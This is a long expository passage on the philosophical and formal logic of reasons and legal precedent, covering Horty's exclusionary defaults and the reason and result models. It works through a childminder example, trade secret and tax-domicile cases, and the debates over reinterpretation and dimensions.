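The objection follows from Horty's definitions. A reason is the premise of a triggered default, and an excluded default is not triggered, so the harm to public education is no longer a reason once Colin has made his promise. This result is right in the drug example, where the object's appearance is no longer evidence of its colour, but it seems wrong for Colin. His promise does nothing to protect public education, and an observer could sensibly say that he ought, all things considered, to choose the public school, even though he is bound to set that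 harm aside.

One could recover this other "ought" by running the theory a second time without δ3. But the theory still could not express, within a single scenario, both that a reason is valid and that Colin may not act on it. Knoks has proposed an alternative model in default logic that is meant to express both. Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* also contrasts exclusion with undercutting, but rejects Raz's motivational account of exclusion and proposes one based on justification.

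Part of the disagreement is about what "exclusionary" should mean. Bart Verheij's *Reason-Based Logic*, another formal system, defines an exclusionary reason as one that makes a rule inapplicable even though its condition is satisfied. Verheij acknowledges that Raz meant a reason not to act for some other reason. Horty's Out is much closer to Verheij's notion. Himma, in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, doubts that practical reasoning needs Raz's notion, since he thinks anything exclusionary reasons do in deliberation can be done without them. Even if Himma is right, Horty would still need Out for reasoning about evidence.

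### Combined reasons and weaker defaults

A ranking of individual reasons does not settle what happens when several of them combine. Nair and Horty describe a man who would rather not travel to a distant relative's wedding. The inconvenience outweighs the pleasure of seeing either his aunt Olive or his aunt Petunia alone, but not the pleasure of seeing both. With one default for each aunt, the theory wrongly concludes that he should stay home, because the inconvenience defeats each default separately.

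Adding a default for the two aunts together, ranked above the inconvenience, gives the right answer. But this combined reason is presumably related to the two separate ones, and no simple rule connects them. For example, two symptoms may each be a reason to give a certain drug, but together indicate a different disease for which the drug is wrong. Nair and Horty know of no successful account of how the strength of a combined reason depends on its parts.

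The factor-based models avoid some of this difficulty. They treat homework and chores together, {f1, f2}, as a single reason, so a decision can rank it above the school night without anyone having to calculate its strength from the strengths of f1 and f2. The two symptoms are harder to accommodate, because these models assume that a set of factors favours the same side as its members. Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons challenges that assumption.

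We usually expect a specific rule to override a general one, but in Horty's theory a default defeats another only if the ordering ranks it higher. For example, birds fly, but penguins are birds that don't. If neither the default about birds nor the one about penguins is ranked above the other, there is one stable scenario in which a penguin flies and another in which it doesn't. Ranking the more specific default higher resolves this case. But when a detailed state law conflicts with a general national one, the more specific law has less authority, and someone has to decide whether specificity or authority matters more.

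A weaker default cannot defeat a stronger one, but it can exclude it. Even if Rachael is less reliable than Eric, her statement that he is unreliable excludes his testimony. Pollock ruled this out because he held that a belief unjustified by a lenient standard must also be unjustified by a stricter one. Horty disagrees, giving the example of a jailhouse informant who says that a respectable witness is unreliable. Under a lenient standard of evidence, the informant's word counts and the witness's testimony is excluded, but under a stricter standard the informant's word does not count, so the testimony stands. As Thomason observes, a more sceptical reasoner may therefore have to believe things that a less sceptical one rejects.

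This is much less plausible for orders, since a captain should not be able to cancel a colonel's order by telling soldiers to ignore it. Horty tentatively suggests extending the conclusion of the colonel's default to include that this default is not excluded. By the definitions above, though, the scenario containing only the captain's default is still stable, because it excludes the colonel's default, which therefore cannot defeat anything. One solution is to add a separate default, stronger than the captain's, with the conclusion that the colonel's order is not excluded.

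### Where the priorities come from

Most of these repairs require someone to supply another priority. Using defaults to set the priorities postpones the question of how to rank defaults, since those defaults may conflict and need ranking too. The parents' disagreement was settled by an agreement that the mother decides about school, and the theory takes that agreement as given.

Thomason raises a similar question about the defaults themselves. A legislature can draft them, but an individual has to learn them, and he doubts that anyone has a good theory of how. It is hard to tell evidence against a default from an exception to it. One could try to estimate the strength of reasons from data, as Benoît Alcaraz, Knoks and David Streit did in a 2024 paper on machine ethics. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper combines a philosophical account of reasons with argumentation theory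 and machine learning.

Rankings can also come from decided cases. When deciding the first evening's case, for instance, the childminder ranked the homework (δ1) above the school night (δ2). Anyone who later questions this ranking can check who made the decision and on what facts.

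## When a past decision forces a new one: the result model and the reason model

The childminder who allowed television because the child had done the homework settled more than one comparison. If homework is reason enough on a school night, then homework and chores together must be too. Horty's reason model, introduced in 2011, collects all the rankings that follow from a decision and requires later decisions to agree with them. The result model, which he formalised in 2004, uses only the facts and the outcome. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) connected the reason model to the line of work that began with HYPO.

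### What one decision ranks

A case, as before, is a triple ⟨X, r, s⟩ of facts, rule and outcome. Let U be a reason for the side that lost and V a reason for the side that won. On the definition that Canavotto gives, the case ranks U below V, written U < V, when

- U ⊆ X, so that every factor in U was present in the case, and
- premise(r) ⊆ V, so that V includes everything on which the court based its decision.

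The court found the premise of its rule sufficient despite U, so it must regard that premise as stronger than U. V contains all the factors in the premise, and perhaps others for the same side, so V is at least as strong as the premise.

Suppose the childminder's first evening was a Monday. The facts were {f1, f2, g1}, for homework, chores and a school night, and the rule was {f1} → allow. The only factor for refusing was g1, and two reasons for allowing contain f1. Leaving aside the empty set, which trivially ranks below both, the decision yields

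- {g1} < {f1}
- {g1} < {f1, f2}

It does not rank {g1} against {f2}, because the childminder did not say whether chores alone would have been enough. It also does not rank rudeness, g2, because the child had behaved well that day.

The set {f1, f2} outranks {g1} because it contains {f1}, and its size is irrelevant. Horty and Bench-Capon warn against counting factors, since one factor may easily outweigh several and the total depends partly on the analyst. One analyst might record the homework as a single factor while another records arithmetic and spelling separately, but the child's case is equally strong either way.

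Measuring strength by containment requires that an extra factor for a side never weakens that side. The two symptoms that each favor a drug but together count against it seemed to violate this requirement. Horty and Bench-Capon handle such examples by treating the combination as a separate factor. Each symptom remains a factor for the drug, and having both is a further factor against it. This works as long as whoever lists the factors already knows about the combination.

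Unlike Prakken and Sartor's representation, the reason model has no rule for the loser, and the winner's rule may contain only some of the factors in the winner's favour. Horty and Bench-Capon assume that each case has a single rule and that everyone can tell what it is. They acknowledge that this leaves out decisions in which judges agree on the outcome for different reasons, or in which a judge offers several rules or none.

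### Keeping the case base consistent

A case base ranks U below V if at least one of its cases does. A single case always ranks the loser's reasons below the winner's, so a contradiction can arise only between cases. A case base is inconsistent if it yields both U < V and V < U for some pair of reasons U and V.

Under the reason model, a court with a consistent case base may decide the facts X for side s on the basis of rule r only if adding ⟨X, r, s⟩ would keep the case base consistent. This constrains the court's reason as well as its outcome, so a court can reach a permissible outcome for an impermissible reason. The definition assumes that existing precedents do not conflict, which Canavotto considers unrealistic for real case law.

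Two cases with opposite outcomes conflict exactly when the reason in each case holds in the facts of the other. Checking this is much quicker than applying the definition directly, which would mean examining every pair of opposing reasons. With m factors on one side and n on the other, there are 2^m × 2^n such pairs, or about 67 million for CATO's 26 factors.

To see why, suppose that case A ranks U below V and case B ranks V below U. By the definition, U contains B's reason and lies within A's facts, so B's reason holds in A. Likewise, V contains A's reason and lies within B's facts, so A's reason holds in B. Conversely, if each reason holds in the other case, then each court saw both reasons and ranked its own above the other's. A court that wants to find for the plaintiff therefore only has to compare its proposed decision with earlier decisions for the defendant. If there are 200, it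 makes 200 comparisons, however many factors the domain has.

Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* that a case base is consistent exactly when some complete table of outcomes agrees with all its cases. The table must assign every possible combination of factors a win for the plaintiff, a win for the defendant or "undetermined", and a side that wins in one situation must also win in any situation that is stronger for it. To represent the court's ground, Liu, Lorini and colleagues leave out of each precedent the winner's factors that the court did not cite. Monday's case thus enters the table as {f1, g1}, a win for the child.

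### When only one outcome is left

An outcome is forced if it is the only one the court can reach, on any ground, without making the case base inconsistent. We can test whether a precedent for side s forces a decision for s in a new case by asking what the court would have to do to decide for the other side.

The other side's best chance is that the court cites every factor in its favour, because a ground with more factors is harder to outrank. By the quick check, even this decision conflicts with the precedent if the precedent's reason holds in the new facts and all the other side's factors were already present in the precedent. Citing fewer factors would not help, since they too were present in the precedent. A consistent case base therefore forces a decision for s exactly when it contains a precedent for s such that

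- the precedent's reason holds in the new case, and
- the new case contains no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

These conditions also determine how a court may distinguish a precedent. It can point out that part of the precedent's reason is missing from the new case, or that the side that lost the precedent now has a factor it lacked before. It cannot rely on the absence of a factor that the earlier court never cited, even if that factor favoured the winner.

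Liu and colleagues illustrate this with trade secrets. In one precedent, the plaintiff won because the defendant had obtained the secret by deception, even though the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. In another, the defendant had bribed an employee but won because the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. If a new defendant used deception and their only defense is that the information was obtainable elsewhere, the plaintiff must win, because the first court found that deception outweighs that defense. But if the new defendant used bribery and their only defense is that the product could be reverse engineered, neither precedent's reason applies, and the court may decide either way.

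Two precedents in a consistent case base cannot force opposite outcomes in the same new case. Suppose that A forces permission and B forces refusal. Then A's reason holds in the new case, and every factor for permission in the new case was present in B, so A's reason also holds in B. By the same argument, B's reason holds in A. The two precedents were therefore in conflict before the new case arose, so the case base was already inconsistent. If the case base is consistent, every new case is forced for one side, forced for the other, or open, and the court can always decide it in a way that keeps its precedents consistent.

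### Setting the court's ground aside

The result model expresses *a fortiori* reasoning in terms of factors. It keeps the condition about opposing factors but is stricter about those that favoured the winner in the precedent. The new case must contain all of them, whether or not the court mentioned them, for the precedent to bind.

This model has its own notion of inconsistency. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one plaintiff won and another lost, although the second had more factors in her favour and fewer against her. No difference between the cases could explain why the stronger plaintiff lost. A third plaintiff whose case fell between theirs would have to win under the first decision and lose under the second.

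The result model is a special case of the reason model, as Liu and colleagues note. If every court cites every factor in the winner's favour, the reason in each precedent is the complete set of those factors, and the reason model's test for a forced outcome becomes the result model's test. Under this reading, Monday's rule is {f1, f2} → allow, and the only ranking that remains is {g1} < {f1, f2}.

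The reason model forces at least as many decisions as the result model. A new case that contains all the winner's factors from the precedent must also contain the ones the court cited, but it can contain the cited ones without the rest. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* describes a strict model, which forces the most decisions of the three. In this model, a precedent binds whenever its reason applies, even if the losing side has new factors. This is close to Alexander's view of precedents as rules.

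The choice between the result model and the reason model depends partly on how much we know about the earlier decision. If the judge gave no ground, we can infer only that all the factors for the winner together outweighed all the factors against, and this is all the result model records. If the judge did give a ground, the result model ignores it, even though the parties in the next case would reasonably rely on it.

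### Three evenings of television

On Tuesday, which is also a school night, the child has done the homework but not the chores. The facts are {f1, g1}. The childminder would like to refuse, and the only factor available as a ground is the school night. That decision would rank

{f1} < {g1}

but Monday's decision ranked {g1} < {f1}. The reason model therefore forces the childminder to allow the television. The test for a forced outcome gives the same answer without any rankings, because Monday's reason, f1, holds again and g1 was present on Monday.

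The result model does not force permission, because f2 is missing. Together the two decisions would rank

{f1} < {g1} < {f1, f2}

which is a perfectly coherent view. Homework alone would not be enough on a school night, but homework and chores would be. The trouble is that the childminder said on Monday that the homework was enough. A child who did the homework on Tuesday for that reason would have a legitimate complaint, and only the reason model upholds it.

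On Wednesday the child has done the homework but has been rude, so the facts are {f1, g1, g2}. Rudeness is an opposing factor that Monday's case lacked, so neither model forces permission. But the reason model still restricts the grounds on which the childminder may refuse. The table lists every possible decision, again leaving out the empty set.

| Decision and ground | Rankings it would add | Consistent with Monday? |
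|---|---|---|
| Refuse because of {g1} | {f1} < {g1}; {f1} < {g1, g2} | No |
| Refuse because of {g2} | {f1} < {g2}; {f1} < {g1, g2} | Yes |
| Refuse because of {g1, g2} | {f1} < {g1, g2} | Yes |
| Allow because of {f1} | {g1}, {g2} and {g1, g2} each below {f1} and below {f1, f2} | Yes |

The childminder may refuse on these facts, but the reason given has to include the rudeness. Giving only "it's a school night" as the reason would contradict Monday's decision. The result model cannot distinguish these two refusals, because it treats any refusal as resting on both g1 and g2.

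### How far a single precedent reaches

The four household factors can combine in sixteen ways. Under the reason model, Monday's decision forces permission in the four combinations that include f1 and exclude g2. Under the result model, it forces permission only in the two of those that also include f2. With so few factors, a few decisions would determine the outcome on most evenings.

Trade secret law is different. *Mason*, the case about the cocktail recipe, had three factors for the plaintiff (F6, F15 and F21) and two for the defendant (F1 and F16). Under the result model, it forces a win for any plaintiff who has those three factors, with or without CATO's ten other plaintiff factors, provided the defendant has no factors other than F1 and F16. This covers 2^12, or 4,096, of the 67 million possible combinations of factors, about one in 16,000. If the court had based its decision on the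 security measures (F6) alone, the reason model would raise this to 2^14, about one in 4,000. Many of these combinations could never occur in practice, so the fractions are only a rough guide, but they show why Bench-Capon objects that courts can too easily escape a precedent under the result model by pointing to some distinguishing factor, and why he thinks the reason model helps only to some extent.

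Bench-Capon's remedy is to apply precedents to separate issues instead of whole cases. An issue that depends on two factors has only four possible descriptions, so courts soon cover them all. He calculates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle every issue in his version of the trade secret hierarchy, even under the result model, and that the reason model would need considerably fewer. Someone first has to decide which factors belong to which issue, but the extra work seems worthwhile.

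### What remains open

When no precedent forces an outcome, the models do not provide one, so the court has to assess the merits as it would if no one had ever decided a similar case. In the reason model, the new decision then joins the case base and constrains later courts as much as any other decision.

The choice of ground therefore matters even to someone who cares only about future outcomes. Suppose that on Wednesday the childminder refuses because of the rudeness alone. If the child does the homework and is rude again on Saturday, which is not a school night, the facts are {f1, g2} and the childminder must refuse. If Wednesday's refusal was based on the rudeness and the school night together, the childminder could decide either way on Saturday. Horty and Bench-Capon note that courts likewise constrain later decisions less when they cite more factors. A cautious court can therefore cite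 more factors to settle the current dispute while leaving related questions open.

A past decision can force an outcome without forcing the reason for it. If Monday's facts recur on Thursday, the childminder must allow the television, but this time may give the chores as the reason. This adds a ranking that Monday's decision did not contain, {g1} < {f2}, so from then on the child can rely on the chores alone on an ordinary school night.

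A reason that outweighs two opposing factors separately need not outweigh them together. Suppose the childminder had allowed television on a Saturday because of the homework, despite rudeness. Together with Monday's decision, this would give {g1} < {f1} and {g2} < {f1}. If the child is then rude on a school night, the childminder may still refuse, as long as the refusal rests on both factors, because no decision has yet ranked {g1, g2} against {f1}. Horty and Bench-Capon use a case of this kind against Lamond's version of the theory. Lamond says that each time a court follows a precedent, it adds facts to a list of those that are not enough to defeat the precedent's reason. A list of individual facts cannot express the possibility that two of them are enough together.

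The order in which cases arise also affects where the law ends up. If Saturday's case of homework and rudeness comes first and the childminder refuses because of the rudeness, that decision forces a refusal when the same thing happens on a school night. But if the school night comes first and the childminder allows the television because of the homework, that decision forces permission on Saturday. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty (2015) accepts that the process is piecemeal. He argues that courts are best understood as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons, although he also proves his account equivalent to one in which they revise rules.

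How orderly that shared ranking has to be is less clear. Suppose that after Monday the childminder makes three more decisions, each about an evening with one factor on either side:

- homework and rudeness: refuse, so {f1} < {g2}
- chores and rudeness: allow, so {g2} < {f2}
- chores and a school night: refuse, so {f2} < {g1}

Monday's ranking of {g1} below {f1} completes a cycle in which homework outweighs a school night, which outweighs chores, which outweigh rudeness, which outweighs homework. No fixed weights for the four factors could produce these decisions. Yet the case base is consistent by the reason model's definition, because it never ranks the same two reasons in opposite orders.

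The model would detect the circle if it let rankings chain. The first three decisions ranked the school night below homework, homework below rudeness, and rudeness below chores, so together they would have forced the childminder to give permission on the last evening. Horty and Bench-Capon mention an older system of Bench-Capon's that chains rankings in this way, and a compromise that allows chains only among factors that promote the same value. Chaining would make precedents bind more often, but it would also attribute to the childminder a comparison of chores with school nights that the childminder never made. That objection is reasonable when different people made the decisions and none of them meant to endorse the whole chain. It is much weaker when one person made all four, since the child could fairly ask how much weight the childminder gives to chores.

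## Do precedents lay down rules or rank reasons?

We can also describe Wednesday's refusal as a change to the rules. On Monday the childminder made a rule that a child who has done the homework may watch television. On Wednesday the childminder narrowed that rule so that it no longer covered rude children, and added a second rule that a rude child may not watch. Many legal theorists think the common law grows in this way, as courts make rules and later courts add exceptions. Horty proved that, on a suitable definition of narrowing, this account permits exactly the same decisions as the account that ranks reasons.

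### Narrowing the earlier rule

If later courts can rewrite a rule, it is not obvious how the rule binds them. Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, answered that the two formal conditions on distinguishing limit how courts can rewrite the rule: the new version must be narrower, and it must still support the outcome of every case that relied on the old one. So the childminder cannot replace Monday's rule with "chores done", which would cover children who have not done their homework. The childminder also cannot change it to "homework done, unless it is a school night", because Monday was a school night and the child was allowed to watch.

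For the equivalence to hold, the exception has to be the ground of the competing decision. Suppose a court wants to decide facts X for one side on ground R, and an earlier court decided facts Y for the other side on ground R′. Either rule may then need an exception:

- If R′ holds in X, the earlier rule gives the wrong outcome in the new case, so it needs the exception "unless R". It still supports its own case only if R did not hold in Y.
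- If R holds in Y, the new rule gives the wrong outcome in the earlier case, so it needs the exception "unless R′". It still supports its own case only if R′ does not hold in X.

The revision therefore fails only when R′ holds in X and R holds in Y, which is exactly when the quick check finds a conflict. The court can repeat the comparison for every earlier decision that went the other way, starting each time from the ground originally given. It can revise the rules successfully exactly when its decision is consistent with the ranking derived from the case base, as *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* establishes.

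Wednesday's options are therefore the same as before. The exception "unless rude" works because the child behaved well on Monday. The new rule may need an exception too. If the childminder had once allowed television because of chores, despite rudeness, the new rule would become "refuse if rude, unless the chores are done". That rule would still justify Wednesday's refusal, since the child had not done the chores.

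Horty thinks the ranking explains why courts may revise rules only in this limited way, and that the revision account does not. The restrictions keep a court from contradicting comparisons that earlier courts made.

The two accounts also fit legal practice differently. In *Police Department v. Mosley* (1972), the US Supreme Court said the government may not restrict expression because of its content. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it made an exception for child pornography. If *Ferber* rewrote the rule in *Mosley*, lawyers should be able to cite *Mosley* for the exception, but, as the philosopher Adam Rigoni points out, they have to cite *Ferber*. We would expect this if *Ferber* simply added a ranking, but it is only modest evidence, because a rule theorist can say the current rule comes from both cases together.

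### Rules that exclude reasons

Raz himself thinks of binding rules as protected reasons, which combine a reason to do something with an exclusionary reason against acting on certain opposing reasons. *Protected Reasons and Precedential Constraint* (Mullins 2020) shows that a model of precedent based on protected reasons is also equivalent to the reason model. In Mullins's model, the ground of a precedent supports the outcome and excludes every opposing reason that held in the case. On Tuesday the homework is done again, so Monday's decision prevents the childminder from refusing because of the school night. On Wednesday the childminder can refuse because of the rudeness, which Monday's decision does not exclude.

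The quick check also explains this equivalence. An old ground excludes a new one if the new one held in the old case, but it does this in the new case only if the old ground holds there too. A court therefore relies on an excluded reason exactly when the old ground holds in the new case and the new ground held in the old one.

The two models still give different accounts of what judges do with the reasons on the losing side. On Wednesday the childminder may refuse because of the school night and the rudeness together, even though Monday's decision excludes the school night on its own. This would be odd if excluding a reason meant ignoring it. Mullins notes that, for Raz, excluding a reason means only that one must not base the judgment on it, but the combined ground is still based partly on the school night. It seems more natural to say that the school night is too weak a reason by itself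 but adds something to the rudeness.

Exclusion better explains how a precedent can bind a judge who strongly disagrees with it. An excluded reason stays excluded however strong the judge thinks it is, whereas a ranking taken from a precedent conflicts with the judge's own, and the ranking model needs a further principle to settle which prevails. Exclusion therefore suits strictly binding precedents and ranking suits persuasive ones, such as decisions from another country, so the two models could work together.

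### Whether anything but a rule can constrain

Neither equivalence would satisfy Alexander and Sherwin, because they reject judges' power to make exceptions. In their view, a precedent constrains a judge only if it can make her decide against her own view of the merits. A rule can do this because she can tell that its conditions hold even when she dislikes the result. But if she may distinguish a precedent whenever some new fact seems important, she will tend to follow precedents she likes and distinguish the others. They argue that analogies do not help, because she needs her own moral views to tell which similarities matter.

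In *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, Rigoni (2014) replies that at best these criticisms apply equally to strict-rule theories. Since judges rarely state the ratio in a fixed form, a reluctant judge can construct a rule that suits her. Rigoni adds that strict-rule theories leave out the practice of distinguishing, which reason-based theories explain.

A more direct answer is that the reason model does constrain people who disagree with a precedent. On Tuesday the childminder wanted to refuse and could not, and we established this by comparing sets of factors, without asking who was right about homework. Alexander and Sherwin are right that the model constrains less often than a strict rule would, and that a judge who can persuade others to recognise a new factor can often avoid following the precedent. But the strict rule model constrains more only because it denies lower courts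 a power they regularly use.

### Decisions with more than one ground

Every case discussed so far has had a single ground, drawn from its own facts. In 2015 Rigoni proposed amendments to the reason model for decisions that do not fit this pattern.

Some decisions rest on several grounds, each of which would have been enough. Suppose the childminder had said on Monday, "You've done your homework, and anyway you've done your chores." If we record the ground as {f1, f2}, we get only {g1} < {f1, f2}, as though the child had needed both. Rigoni wants the model to allow more than one rule in a case. Monday's decision then yields

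- {g1} < {f1}
- {g1} < {f2}

and a child who has done only the chores can rely on it too. The formal change is slight, since one could get the same effect by entering the case twice, once with each ground.

It is harder to say which ground is the ratio. On one standard definition, the ratio is the rule without which the court would have had to decide differently. Neither ground meets this definition, because the other would have been enough to support the decision. Taken literally, the definition makes both grounds *obiter dicta*, so a court that gave two sufficient reasons would bind later courts less than a court that gave one. This result can't be right, and Rigoni's amendment avoids it.

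Courts also sometimes state the ratio in terms of facts that were not present in the case. Mullins remarks that this seems especially plausible for appeal courts. The childminder might say on Monday that homework is enough on a school night, and so is half an hour's reading if the school has set no homework. The reason model cannot record the rule about reading, because a ground must be present in the facts of its case. Rigoni's amendment for such "framework" cases resembles CATO's hierarchy, in which basic factors support more general ones. The amendment makes the model more realistic but also brings it closer to the rule model, since a court can then settle questions not yet brought before it.

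### Reinterpreting the earlier ground

The childminder could also avoid following Monday's decision by narrowing its rule. On Tuesday, when the child has done the homework but not the chores, the childminder could say that Monday's decision depended on both. "Homework and chores done" is narrower than "homework done" and still supports Monday's outcome, so it meets both of Raz's conditions, although it contradicts what the childminder said on Monday. This move adds a fact that favoured the child on Monday and is missing on Tuesday, rather than adding the ground of the new decision as an exception, so the equivalence theorem does not cover it.

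Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, calls this restrictive reinterpretation. In his example, an airline refuses to carry a passenger's dog, which poses a safety or hygiene risk. The court finds that the airline discriminated, because the dog is an assistance animal. The dog is also on a leash, but the court does not rely on that. If another passenger then brings an assistance dog without a leash, and the risk is again the only reason in the airline's favor, the court must find for the passenger under the reason model. But if the court reads the precedent as also depending on the leash, the precedent no longer applies.

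Real courts do this. English law once had a doctrine of common employment, which protected employers from liability when one employee injured another. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading earlier precedents as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity.

If courts can do this without limit, they can replace the ground of every precedent with the full set of factors that favoured the winner. Mullins proves that the reason model then forces exactly the same outcomes as the result model, so the courts' stated grounds no longer constrain later courts. The American legal realist Karl Llewellyn described the extreme form of this practice as confining a case to its particular facts.

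Mullins thinks that treating the missing leash as a factor for the airline, so that the later court would be distinguishing the precedent, works well enough in this case, but that treating absences as factors doesn't work in general. The court may have no information about a leash, which is different from knowing that there wasn't one. And the absence of a factor is often neutral, as when a defendant in a trade secret case has not bribed anybody. Gabriel Broughton has shown that one very plausible way of adding negative factors also makes the reason model collapse into the result model, and a similar problem arises when facts come in degrees.

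Horty responds that restrictive reinterpretation is implied overruling, not a legitimate form of distinguishing. Mullins largely agrees, and observes that distinguishing adds information to the case base, while reinterpretation can only remove it. When the childminder distinguished Monday's decision on Wednesday by refusing because of rudeness, this added {f1} < {g2} and left Monday's rankings unchanged. If the childminder reinterprets Monday's decision, {g1} < {f1} is lost and only {g1} < {f1, f2} remains.

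The difference affects what a later court has to justify. An earlier court had authority only over the facts before it, so a later court that relies on a new fact does not challenge that authority, but one that reinterprets the precedent does. Reinterpreting a precedent still weakens it less than overruling it outright, which would also remove {g1} < {f1, f2}. A court that reinterprets a precedent cannot reverse the old outcome or escape anything that the result model requires. Mullins therefore calls the practice constrained overruling and suggests limiting it to courts that have the power to overrule.

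He also explores a limit based on related cases. In the simplest version, two cases are related if they have the same outcome and ground and share at least one opposing factor, and a court must reinterpret related cases together. Suppose a second passenger won because her dog was an assistance animal. Her dog posed the same risk as the first and had no leash, but it had a separate ticket. The court cannot change the shared ground to "assistance animal on a leash", which does not fit the second case, or to "assistance animal with a ticket", which does not fit the first. It can add only factors that both cases contain, and here there are none. A ground therefore becomes harder to reinterpret as courts apply it to more varied facts.

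This looks like a good solution, but Mullins hesitates to make it a strict requirement, because a ground could then bind courts beyond the facts of the cases in which they had applied it. He prefers to treat it as a matter of coherence: a court that reads two similar precedents differently just to avoid both breaks no formal rule but will look unprincipled. This defence gives up quite a lot, because an earlier court's stated ground becomes only an informal constraint on courts that may reinterpret precedents. A child who did the homework on Tuesday because of what the childminder said on Monday could complain of unfairness, but could not show that Monday's decision forced the childminder to allow the television. The reason model is unaffected for courts that may not reinterpret precedents.

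### Why follow a decision one thinks is wrong?

Suppose a judge accepts that a precedent ranks one reason above another, but thinks the ranking is mistaken. She can use the formal models to work out which decisions would be consistent with the precedent, but the models do not give her a reason to keep her decision consistent with it.

A doctrine of precedent can be useful without binding judges to mistakes. Lamond points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the law sometimes leaves a dispute open, so that either outcome would be acceptable. A decision then settles the question without being wrong, and a legal system could treat only decisions of that kind as binding. Such a doctrine would not be redundant, as it would be if it bound judges only to outcomes the law already required. Common law systems make wrong decisions binding too.

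Horty (2025) justifies precedent as a way for a group to construct a shared ranking of reasons. People who make decisions for the same group often disagree about which reasons matter more. If two parents each followed their own ranking, whether their child could watch television would depend on which parent was home. They could try to agree on a complete ranking in advance, but they would have to compare many combinations of reasons, most of which would never arise. With precedent, each parent settles only the comparisons needed to decide the cases that come up, and accepts the other's decisions in return.

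On this account, a judge follows a ranking she disagrees with for much the same reason that people accept the result of a vote they lost. This is persuasive when reasonable people could rank the reasons either way, but less so when the earlier court made a mistake, because the group gains little from sharing a mistake beyond knowing what to expect.

Mistakes can also be hard to remove, because later decisions add rankings to the case base and only overruling or reinterpretation takes any away. Suppose Monday's decision was a mistake, but the childminder follows it on Tuesday and again gives the homework as the reason. If the childminder later overrules Monday's decision, Tuesday's still ranks the school night below homework. Tuesday's decision is also the stronger precedent for a child who has done only the homework, because it binds even under the result model. To correct the mistake, someone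 with the authority to overrule would have to find every decision that followed it. Whether a household, a court system or a machine can do this depends on who has that authority.

The order in which cases arise, which affected the childminder's decisions, can matter as much as what people think. In the earlier example, the mother ranks homework above school nights, and the father ranks them the other way round. She must decide about an evening with homework, chores and a school night, and he must decide about one with homework and a school night but no chores. Both follow precedent. Where it doesn't settle the matter, the mother would allow the television because of the homework, and the father would refuse it because of the school night.

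| Evening | If the mother decides first | If the father decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's: {f1, f2, g1} | She allows it because of the homework | She may allow it, but her ground must include the chores |
| Father's: {f1, g1} | He must allow it | He refuses because of the school night |
| Later evenings with {f1, g1} | Both must allow it | Both must refuse it |

The parents have the same opinions and face the same two evenings in both columns, but homework becomes permanently enough on a school night in only one household. When the father decides first, both parents can reach the outcome they want, because the chores give the mother something new to rely on. When the mother decides first, the father has nothing new to rely on and has to give way.

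The order in which the cases came up seems irrelevant to which parent is right about homework. A defender of precedent can reply that the parents need a definite answer and that neither of them chose the order. That is a fair reply for a household, but in court one side may be able to influence the order. An airline that expects many disputes about assistance dogs could settle with the passengers who have the strongest cases and let weaker cases go to judgment first. A higher court could later reconsider the decisions together, but this would harm passengers and airlines that had relied on the first ones.

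## Facts that come in degrees and factors that support other factors

So far every fact, such as whether the assistance dog was on a leash or the child had done the homework, has been either present or absent. But many facts that matter to courts and parents come in degrees. A child who asks for television ten minutes after bedtime has a better case than one who asks two hours after it, but a factor such as "it is late" treats the two alike. If the childminder once let a child watch television at ten minutes past bedtime because the homework was done, the reason model would require the same decision at midnight. Separate factors for "half an hour late" and "an hour late" would help, but someone would have to choose the cut-offs before knowing which ones will matter.

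### Reasons of the form "at least this much"

HYPO's dimensions record information that CATO's factors leave out. In 2019 Horty extended both the result model and the reason model to dimensions. A dimension is a set of values with one ordering for each side. The two orderings are opposite, so a value that is better for one side is worse for the other. A fact situation assigns a value to every dimension.

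Prakken compares the dimensional models using a tax problem that he and Sartor introduced in 1998. A court must decide whether the fiscal domicile of someone who has lived abroad for a time, meaning his home for tax purposes, has changed. A longer stay and a larger share of income earned abroad both favour change, while keeping his house in his home country favours no change. Suppose there is one precedent, in which a taxpayer spent 30 months abroad, earned 60% of his income there and kept his house, and the court found that his domicile had changed.

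The result model extends easily to facts that come in degrees. The precedent requires a finding of change only if the new case is at least as favourable to change on every dimension, which here means at least 30 months and at least 60%.

The reason model also requires reasons, and a number alone is not a reason for either side, so Horty uses magnitude factors. A magnitude factor holds when the value on a dimension favours a side at least as much as some reference value. "At least 12 months abroad" is a reason for change, and "at most 24 months abroad" is a reason for no change. A stay of 18 months satisfies both. Suppose the court in the precedent gave "at least 12 months abroad" as its ground. The taxpayer had been away much longer than that, so the precedent should also apply to shorter stays, down to 12 months.

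### How the reason model collapsed

Suppose a taxpayer in a new case spent 24 months abroad, earned 75% of his income there and kept his house. In Horty's first dimensional version of the reason model, the court may find no change on the ground that he was abroad for at most 24 months. It may do so even though the precedent seems to settle his case the other way, since 12 months was enough there and his share of foreign income is higher. Two decisions conflict only if the ground for each holds in the facts of the other. "At least 12 months" holds in the new case, but "at most 24 months" does not hold in the precedent, where the stay was 30 months, so the decisions are consistent.

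Horty proved that a court can always escape in this way unless the result model binds it. Suppose the result model does not force a decision for side s in a new case. The proof constructs a ground for deciding against s:

1. For every precedent in favour of s, there is at least one dimension on which the new case is not as good for s as the precedent was. Choose one such dimension for each precedent.
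2. For each chosen dimension, take the reason that its value favours the other side at least as much as the new case's value does.
3. Combine these reasons into a single ground. It holds in the new case, because it only describes the values found there.
4. The ground did not hold in any of the precedents for s, because each precedent fails the part that was constructed from it.
5. A decision against s on this ground therefore conflicts with none of them, and the reason model allows it.

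So the dimensional reason model forces a decision only when the result model does. As before, the converse also holds, so the two models force the same decisions, and the ground a court gives makes no difference.

Factors had prevented this because lacking a reason for one side is not automatically a reason for the other. On Tuesday the child had done the homework but not the chores, and the childminder could not cite the missing chores as a reason to refuse. Horty shows that this protection disappears if we translate such cases into dimensions, combining each side's factors into a single dimension. The childminder can then refuse because the child has done only the homework.

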